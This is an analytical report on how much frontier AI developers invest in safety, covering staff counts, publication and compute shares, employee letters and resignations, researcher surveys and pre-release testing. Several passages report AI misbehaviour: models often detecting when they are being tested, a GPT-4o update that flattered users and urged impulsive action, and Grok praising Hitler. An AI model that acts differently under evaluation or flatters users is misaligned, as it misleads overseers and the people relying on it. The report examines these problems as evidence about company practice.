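Whether the number of safety staff or their share of the company is more informative depends on what they do. If they mostly test models, and the company releases as many models as before, 200 people can test each one more thoroughly than 100 could, and the size of the rest of the company makes little difference. The share matters more if they have to keep up with everything the rest of the company is building, or win arguments with it. It also matters who else the company hired. If the research staff grew from 500 to 1,000 and the other new employees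 were salespeople and lawyers, safety would still have 20% of the researchers.

Over about a year, sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of advertised jobs at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. As the companies fill these jobs, safety's share of all staff will tend to fall, even if nobody leaves safety for capabilities research (work to make models more powerful).

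### Estimates of headcount

The best-known count is by Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in her March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, she found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%.

Olson called the figure "a rough estimate", and Mentat notes that her method is undisclosed and that "safety" could cover several different jobs. The percentage also compares a specialised group with all employees. If half of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers, and all the safety staff were among them, safety's share of technical staff would be nearly 7%, twice its share of all staff. That is still low for companies whose leaders talk about human extinction.

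Another estimate shows how much the definition matters. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of 604 full-time technical safety researchers at all active organisations, including universities and non-profits. It put Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15, whereas Mentat puts OpenAI at about 200. Hiring in the months between the two estimates is unlikely to explain the gap. The lower figure covers teams that do technical safety research full-time and relies partly on what organisations publish, so it misses people who build safeguards or spend only part of their week on safety. The analysis may well also undercount researchers at companies that have grown quickly. Because the gap is thirteenfold, anyone quoting either figure for OpenAI should say who it includes.

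The analysis is more useful for the trend across the field. The number of technical safety researchers grew faster than expected, exceeding an earlier model's prediction of 484 for 2025. This doesn't show that safety's share of the industry grew, because the companies were also hiring rapidly. Three days after Olson's column, according to Mentat, OpenAI was reported to be planning to nearly double its staff within the year. To keep its safety share steady, it would need nearly 200 more safety staff on the broad definition, equal to about a third of all the technical safety researchers in the 2025 count.

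Differences between companies are easier to trust than the average. Mentat reports an estimate of two or three people for xAI's safety team. Three people would be 3.4% of a company with about 90 employees, and xAI is far larger than that. Competitive pressure cannot explain much of this difference, since OpenAI faces the same pressure and has many more safety staff. Unless xAI gives safety work to people with other job titles, it appears to be either severely under-investing in safety or unconcerned about it.

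### What companies publish

Researchers can count a company's publications without its help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (going back to 2016), 86 from Anthropic's (going back to 2021) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index (which begins in 2023). It used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title how likely the publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded to one. A regression turned these counts into a smooth estimate of each company's safety share over time.

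Unexpectedly, OpenAI's share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally.

This is weak evidence that Anthropic now cares less about safety, because the count covered the company's main research page but not the separate site where its alignment team publishes much of its work. If Anthropic published 20 posts on the main page in a year, 8 of them on safety, and another 15 safety posts on the other site, the measured share would be 40% but the true share would be 66% (23 of 35). A gradual move by safety researchers to the second site would have lowered the measured share even if they were writing more. The author also suggested that Anthropic's product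 teams may have become more vocal.

Rounding adds another error. Ten titles that Gemini gave a 40% chance of being about safety would count as no safety publications, although on average four of them should be. The kinds of publication counted also differ between companies. OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does, and Google DeepMind's index lists research papers of every kind. Many of those papers are about science or practical applications, which lowers the company's safety share but doesn't imply that it neglects the safety of its chatbots. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do.

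The most serious problem with counting publications is that companies rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model, while safety research is often harmless to share and good for their reputation. A company with 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects might publish 15 of the safety projects and 5 of the capabilities projects. Safety would then make up 75% of its publications but only 20% of its research. If the company later became more secretive about capabilities, safety's share of its publications would rise even if its research stayed the same. OpenAI's rise could therefore reflect more safety work or more secrecy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found greater secrecy at OpenAI, which makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

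### Safety research across the field

Conference papers give a wider view, though many of their authors work at universities rather than AI companies. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Another version of the model then coded the safety and ethics papers in detail and dropped those that mentioned the subject only in passing.

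Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The models classified papers imperfectly. When a model from another company repeated the second pass on a sample, the two models' classifications matched for 85% of papers on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, and much of that agreement could have been chance. But errors of this kind could not produce a thirteenfold rise in safety's share. Ethics, which covers matters such as discrimination and privacy, stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout. Safety therefore overtook ethics without reducing its overall share, although ethics ended up with a smaller share (4.2%) at the purely technical conferences.

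Of the 2,182 safety papers over the whole period, 72% were on three subjects. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounted for 35%. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, accounted for 19%, and training methods for alignment accounted for 18%. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, deceptive scheming by models, or ways of controlling models that might be scheming. These subjects relate closely to the dangers companies name when they explain why safety matters.

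That last figure probably understates the work. The study assigned each paper one main subject, so a paper on extracting weapons advice from a chatbot might count only as red-teaming. Companies publish many of their dangerous-capability tests in system cards instead of submitting them to conferences, and details about biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish anywhere. Even so, the growth of "safety research" as a whole is a poor measure of how much effort goes into the most serious risks.

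The evidence that safety researchers use is narrow as well. A paper could count under more than one type.

| Type of evidence or method | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Silva's main argument is about whom this research protects. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions classed most work on social bias as ethics. But the gap supports Sarah Shoker's complaint that attention to superintelligence does not imply attention to present harms. It is also a practical weakness for anyone worried mainly about catastrophes, because automated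 tests reveal little about how people will misuse a model or trust it too much once they have it.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, an unusually specific commitment for the industry.

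Because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had "up to that point", the company could have kept it while safety's share of the total shrank. OpenAI's computing power has grown enormously since, and Epoch AI estimates that the company committed about $50 billion to it for 2026, roughly triple the 2025 budget. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fixed amount that starts as 20% of the total falls to less than 7% after one year and about 2% after two.

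OpenAI did not keep the promise, according to Fortune (2024). When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account and told Fortune that the shortage grew worse after the board, which included Sutskever, tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. One source said the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year plan.

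Anonymous former colleagues may have grievances, especially after a boardroom fight, and their testimony doesn't establish how much computing power the team received. Still, this many insiders rarely agree on something so specific, and Leike made the claim under his own name. OpenAI had set no schedule and arranged no outside check, so only insiders could tell whether it was falling behind.

The episode best fits under-investment, in which leaders accept that the problem is serious but give chips to other work when there aren't enough. Unconcern is a poor explanation because OpenAI made the promise at all, although it might have wanted the publicity. Competitive pressure explains more, because OpenAI could use the same chips to serve ChatGPT's customers or train its next model. But it already knew this when it made the promise in July 2023, eight months after launching ChatGPT. It was also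 widely thought to be ahead of its rivals then, and models of technology races predict that a leader has room to do more for safety.

### Computing power in 2026

More recent figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed three measures that any developer could report, including how it divides its computing power. Anthropic said it chose this measure because computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

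About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. For research carried out by AI systems, the share was about 12%. The difference matters because Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's research and development work. If AI does more of the research, it will become harder to judge a company's priorities by counting its human researchers and easier to judge them by how it divides its computing power.

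Anthropic calls the 6% figure conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the computing power for classifiers that screen requests. It also says that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. An interpretability team can learn a great deal by studying an existing model, so safety's share of researchers could be far larger than its share of computing power.

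These points are reasonable, but Anthropic did the classifying itself, and the figure leaves out the computing power that serves customers, so safety research takes a smaller share of the company's total. A single week also gives no baseline. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures, and regular, checked figures would be much more useful than one week's figure.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. This percentage is easy to confuse with OpenAI's old promise. The company did not say how much of its total computing power it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new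 AI safety monitoring* noted. If it monitored a tenth, the monitoring would use about 2% of the total. Even so, this is a real expense that OpenAI says it will not pass on to customers, and it brings no obvious commercial benefit beyond preventing accidents.

This kind of monitoring needs few people. At Anthropic, automated systems flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity for a closer look each week, and only the most urgent 50 or so go to a person, according to IT之家. A count of safety staff would leave out nearly all of this work, as well as the risk that the automated reviewers share the blind spots of the models they check.

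Comparing companies would require common definitions. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log everything it runs, sort it into categories, and publish the totals every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. Anything that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also made them safer. The report would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects not counted as capabilities research, so that readers could judge whether the company had labelled them honestly.

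In one of their made-up examples, a company uses 64% of its computing power over a fortnight for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that look for misuse, while most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. A critic could accurately say that safety research gets 4% of the total. Its share of the computing power used for research is about 6% (4 out of 68). The company could add the classifiers and say, also accurately, that 8% of its computing power goes to safety.

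Dean and Larsen admit that the line between capabilities and other research is hard to draw, and that companies would be tempted to mislabel projects. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, which is accurate enough to verify the slowdown they have in mind, where capabilities research falls from about two-thirds of a company's computing power to a fifth. If they mean 6% of all computing power, though, the error could be as large as everything Anthropic reported devoting to safety research, and an auditor might miss an increase in safety's share from 3% to 6%.

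### A third of the research budget

In a 2024 *Science* paper, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They thought safety funding should be comparable to capabilities funding.

Anthropic's 6% is not directly comparable, because a budget pays for people as well as chips, and "ethical use" is broader than safety research. Suppose computing power takes a fraction w of the research budget, safety gets a share c of that computing power, and it gets a share p of everything else, which is mostly salaries. Safety's share of the whole budget is then

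wc + (1 − w)p.

If w is 0.8, c is 6% and p is 20%, the share going to safety is 8.8%. The values of w and p are invented. Even if every researcher in the company worked on safety, the share would be only about 25% without a change in computing power. To reach a third with p at 20%, the company would have to raise c to about 37%. On these assumptions, a company can't reach the target without moving computing power to safety, which would slow down its next model.

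A shortage of money is a less convincing excuse. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the document that Anthropic filed with regulators before selling shares to the public as showing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. One per cent of the remaining money would pay 1,300 researchers $1 million each for a year, which is more than three times as many as Olson counted at four companies. However, experienced safety researchers are much scarcer than money, and companies that compete for the same few hundred people may mostly raise those people's salaries. A company can expand its safety work faster by reassigning its own capabilities researchers, as Anthropic did with some of its researchers in 2026.

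Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is mildly worrying, but a company selling shares has good reason to sound like a normal business, and its spending is better evidence than what it tells investors.

A fixed share that applied to every company would leave their competitive positions roughly unchanged, whereas a company that moved a quarter of its chips to safety on its own would fall behind. But companies could meet the target by relabelling existing work. Research that teaches a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could call its ordinary product work "alignment" and report a large increase without changing anything. Dean and Larsen's strict definition would prevent this, but it would also exclude some of the most useful safety work.

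The share of resources spent on safety also doesn't measure how good the research is or whether anyone acts on it. Twenty people who can stop a launch may do more for safety than 200 whose reports arrive after the decision. NASA had access to engineers who understood the *Challenger*'s seals, but it had no process that let them win the argument. Counting how often safety staff have delayed launches, and how often executives have overruled them, would be better evidence of their authority than any headcount. Even with that authority, though, two or three people cannot properly examine every model that a company like xAI releases.

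## What employees and researchers report

Employees know whether anyone listens when a safety team objects to a launch, which outsiders can't tell from the number of safety staff. But few of them speak in public, and those who do may have a grievance or a stake in the company's share price.

### What Coxon alleged and what his colleagues confirmed

The latest argument began in September 2026 with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the long first stage of training a model. He accused many people at OpenAI of failing to grasp the stakes, and people at Anthropic of grasping them but racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure on it, though, as The Next Web pointed out, he did not say it was fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether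 to build such systems. He left the industry and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), called on other staff to rethink their work.

Nearly all of this concerns beliefs and motives. Coxon came closest to describing events inside the companies when he told Axios that models often detect when someone is testing them, which he said is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". That makes safety tests less trustworthy, but the problem is industry-wide and does not show that any one developer is careless.

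Two people who lead safety teams at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon while still working there. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and went on to say, in words close to Coxon's post, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Nolan quoted Samuel Marks, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks also confirmed that commercial pressure and fear of rivals keep the companies building.

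In the remarks that reporters quoted, the two men corroborated only that some of the people in charge of safety research at Anthropic think the technology might kill everyone and do not know how to make it safe. Neither endorsed Coxon's main charge, that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger came closer to denying it when he wrote "I believe Anthropic is trying its best". Nor did they support Coxon's claims about OpenAI's staff, whom they would be poorly placed to judge. Whether it is irresponsible for Anthropic to carry on depends largely on whether a less careful company would otherwise take its place, and none of the three could know that.

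Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its story on MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon had not described any skipped test or overruled objection, so the companies had few facts to dispute. Amodei, who called for a slowdown that month, later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such warnings from insiders, some of whom still worked at frontier developers.

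### Those who stay and those who leave

Anthropic's staff don't own any of their shares outright until they have worked there for six months. Coxon left after four, when the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months and had the money as well, so his timing is good evidence that he was sincere. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to soften his criticism of it, but he did not. His sincerity doesn't make up for his limited view of Anthropic, where he worked for only four months in a job outside safety.

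Former employees can speak without fearing their manager, but some have a grievance and some go to work for a competitor. They are also likely to have been among the most worried or unhappy employees, so they are a poor guide to what the typical employee thinks. LinkedIn listed about 10,500 OpenAI employees in July 2026. If one in a thousand of them resigned in protest each year, newspapers could report a new resignation nearly every month. A detailed account from one person who resigned can still be excellent evidence that a particular event happened.

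Employees who stay have current knowledge and more to lose, so an admission that embarrasses their employer deserves extra weight. They also need to believe that staying is right. So Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan is better evidence than his statement that it is trying its best. However, speaking out is less risky when the boss agrees, and Amodei has warned about extinction for years. An engineer at a company whose leaders dislike public criticism would take a much greater risk by writing the same thing, so silence there could come from fear as easily as from contentment.

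### The July letter

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of several frontier developers published on 28 July 2026. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development deliberately, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

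akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list from that first day, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence.

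He also passed on an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening. The last figure is probably too high, because the Google signatories include people in its cloud and hardware businesses. These percentages are a minimum for the share of employees who are worried and are little guide to the views of the rest, who may have disagreed, been on holiday or disliked open letters. They also don't show that Anthropic's staff are five times as worried as Google DeepMind's, since employees have an obvious reason to feel safe signing when their chief executive has signed.

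Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter almost at once, so most of their employees risked little by signing. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, perhaps because they feared abuse online more than trouble at work. In an earlier letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were then reportedly negotiating for work on terms that Anthropic had refused. Signing that letter took more nerve because it opposed something the signatories' own employers might have been about to do, though it concerned surveillance and weapons, not superintelligence.

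Seventy of the July signatories left public comments, and many of them blamed competition. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". His colleague Grace Atwood complained that safety across the industry receives "reactionary, well intentioned, momentary attention" before the race resumes. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt that competition was making all the laboratories minimise their work on catastrophic risks. These comments are fairly direct testimony that competition causes companies to under-invest in safety, though they would be more persuasive if any of the three had described a specific case.

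Outsiders disagreed about the letter's value. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that such agreement among bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause". Nate Soares, who runs a non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

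In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a reply of sorts from the legislators behind three state AI laws. They called on the companies to agree with each other immediately on a way to pace development, without waiting for the federal government. At least one signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, had written in his comment that he would like companies to begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily. On 28 August, a month after the letter came out, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than Astra. This did not break a promise, because the letter contained no commitments.

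Three of the people who issued the September warnings, Coxon, Hubinger and Nanda, had also signed the July letter, so the letter and the warnings are not independent evidence.

### Jan Leike and the right to warn

In the best-known earlier departure, Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 after complaining that his superalignment team was short of computing power. He also wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had led the team and fought over the decisions he described, and about half a dozen people familiar with its work supported his account of the shortage. His testimony is therefore far more useful than Coxon's for judging how a company treats its safety staff. He joined Anthropic two weeks later, which gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but he had made his complaint before he announced the move.

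In the week that Leike went public, the news site Vox reported that few others had done so because OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from them.

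In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and regulators. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

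Companies met some of these demands. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that it too had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that autumn. California's SB 53 now protects employees who report a serious danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might well not cover a pretraining researcher such as Coxon. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

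These changes are weak evidence of new priorities, because the companies made them after journalists or other outsiders exposed the old terms, or because a law required them. But they make later testimony easier to interpret. The absence of complaints from former OpenAI staff meant almost nothing before May 2024, when many of them stood to lose a lot of money by complaining, and it means somewhat more now. Employees still have to keep trade secrets, which may be one reason they talk publicly much more about fear than about particular tests or launches.

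### What AI researchers in general want

The people who build frontier models are a small part of the field. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed the wider field four times by writing to researchers who publish in leading conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest survey, conducted in 2024 and published in 2026.

| Survey year | Respondents | Want society to prioritise AI safety research more |
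|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 72% |

Most of the rise came before ChatGPT. *2022 AI expert survey results* reported that the share of researchers wanting more or much more priority for safety research had already risen by 20 points in summer 2022, a few months before the launch. It has barely changed since. But researchers answer the question by comparing what they want with what society does now, and society now does more. Safety's share of papers at the leading conferences rose about thirteenfold between 2020 and 2025. A steady 70% therefore means that researchers' expectations have grown along with the work.

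The question is about society, so a respondent who wants more safety research may be thinking of governments and universities as much as OpenAI. AI Impacts also counts policy work and making models easier to interpret as safety research. The answers show that most of the field thinks the world does too little, but not how much researchers blame frontier developers.

Who answers is another worry. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. A simple calculation gives some idea of how much this matters. If 70% of the 15% who replied in 2023 wanted more safety research, the true figure for everyone invited falls below half only if fewer than 46.5% of the non-respondents agreed:

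0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 46.5% ≈ 50%.

That would require a gap of more than 23 points between people who answered and people who didn't, which is possible but would be surprising. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and that many respondents received $50. About 95% of those who began answering reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The whole sample's median chance of extinction or something similar was 5%. People with a prior interest in the danger evidently did not produce that figure, since researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median.

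The probabilities researchers give are rough. In the 2022 survey, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. When the question specified that this would happen through humanity losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Different people answered the two versions, and the result suggests that many researchers have no firm estimate.

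*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a rival survey, gives a very different impression. In mid-2024, the team asked researchers to say in their own words what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Of the 4,260 respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which has an interest in extinction risk, raises the subject itself and then asks for a probability.

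The two surveys are compatible. A person can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending civilisation and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. But one survey measures estimates of risk and the other measures priorities, which are arguably the better guide to what researchers would do with a larger budget. The AI Impacts survey has the stronger method. Grace, who is not neutral, puts the response rate of O'Donovan's survey at 4%, while O'Donovan's team reports 7.6%. The figures differ because 7.6% of the people invited started the survey, but only about 4.3% gave answers that the researchers analysed.

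*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That goes well beyond what the companies' own employees requested in July.

### The missing survey of company staff

None of these surveys shows what people at frontier developers in particular think. More than three-quarters of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest included civil servants and people in industry. AI Impacts compared industry with academia in 2023 and found a median risk estimate of at least 5% in both groups, but "industry" includes many firms that have never trained a frontier model.

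No adequate survey of safety culture at frontier developers exists, which is strange because other dangerous industries have run such surveys for decades. American hospitals, for example, ask their staff whether they feel free to question people with more authority, and whether anything changes after they report a mistake. An outside body could survey a random sample of staff at each AI company, and taking part would require little money or effort from the company. The survey could ask whether a launch date has ever shortened a test they worked on, and what happened when they last raised a safety concern. The answers would be more useful than another estimate of the chance of extinction, because they would describe events that employees have seen. The researchers would have to guarantee anonymity, publish response rates, and repeat the survey every year to show any trend.

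### Which explanation the testimony favours

Accounts from Anthropic suggest that competitive pressure is driving its staff. Coxon, who left in protest, and Marks, who stayed, both describe people who understand the danger but keep going because they distrust their rivals. That is very hard to reconcile with unconcern. But competitive pressure is also a flattering explanation for employees to give, because it lets them keep building something they fear without thinking badly of themselves. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for superintelligence could also reflect under-investment. Mowshowitz thinks all the leading companies are "massively underinvesting" in alignment and would benefit commercially from doing more of it. If he is right, competition is a weaker excuse than Anthropic's staff believe.

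Based on Leike's account, under-investment in safety best explains OpenAI's behavior in 2023 and 2024. The company's old exit terms suggest something worse. They banned criticism of the company, which mainly protected its image, since confidentiality agreements already protected its secrets. OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety all signed the July letter, so its current research leaders do not appear indifferent to safety. Coxon's claim about many of the other staff rests on one man's impression. An OpenAI employee who signs as viemccoy wrote in July that recent events had shown a need to "dedicate more resources than we thought to alignment", which suggests that the under-investment had not ended.

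Signers also differ in how much they can do about the risks they fear. A junior engineer has few options besides signing a letter, while Amodei and Pachocki can reassign researchers, delay a training run or refuse a launch. Their signatures are evidence of what they believe, but not of whether they use that power.

The evidence from Google DeepMind and Meta is thinner. Wolverton and Nanda suggest competitive pressure at Google, but they are only two people in a large company. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote in July that AI was advancing at a rate society "might not be ready for", a marked change from Yann LeCun's dismissals. Unconcern therefore fits Meta's research leadership less well than it did in 2023, regardless of the company's decisions on releasing models. Employees of xAI have said almost nothing in public, which is compatible with all three explanations.

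## How models were tested and documented before release

Employees rarely describe particular launches in public, but outsiders can learn something about them by using release dates and system cards to compare what a company promised with what it did, and to see how it explained any difference.

### Shorter testing at OpenAI

The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety tests and reported in April 2025 that the company had cut the time allowed for testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but some of those testing o3, which OpenAI released later in April 2025, had less than a week. One of them called this "reckless" and said that demand for the technology was driving the hurry. A GPT-4 tester said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

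OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. This reasonably answers the complaint about time, but the Financial Times had also reported two problems that automation does not solve. OpenAI had often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the version it released, though it said the versions were basically identical. It had also promised to train special versions of its models to find out how much harm someone determined to misuse them could do, but had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model.

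The testers blamed competition. They were well placed to see that testing was rushed, but not necessarily to know why. OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter. The two sides disagreed about whether it had also become worse, which cannot be determined from the number of days alone.

### Late and missing documents

It is easier to check whether a company published a system card on time. Google calls its equivalent a model card.

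| Model | Release | Document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 42 days later | None at launch |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (Google) | 12 February 2026 | Apparently 7 days later | Tests of the older model applied |

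Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and would publish the results when the model became generally available. But it had opened the "experimental" version to non-subscribers within a week, so the label made little difference to the risk. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

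OpenAI's omission was probably less serious, since it released the more capable o3 with a system card two days after GPT-4.1. The day after GPT-4.1's release, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". The omission was consistent with that promise if GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but OpenAI alone decided which models counted as frontier.

xAI released Grok 4 a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch without any safety documentation "reckless". He works for a competitor, but anyone could see that the document was missing.

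The Deep Think case is less certain. The update scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, Google first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later said that it had run additional tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which fits the dates, though Google had not said so.

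Competitive pressure is a weak explanation for most of these delays, because once a company has finished its tests, a few people can write up the results in a few days without delaying the launch. Either the companies had not finished testing, which would be worse than publishing late, or they gave the writing too few staff or too little priority.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model flatter its users. OpenAI said the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later and published two explanations, the second of which was unusually frank.

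OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to be agreed with, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check. The model did well in automated tests before launch and in a trial with a small number of users, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured flattery, so the testers had no results to support their impression, and OpenAI went ahead. It later said this was "the wrong call".

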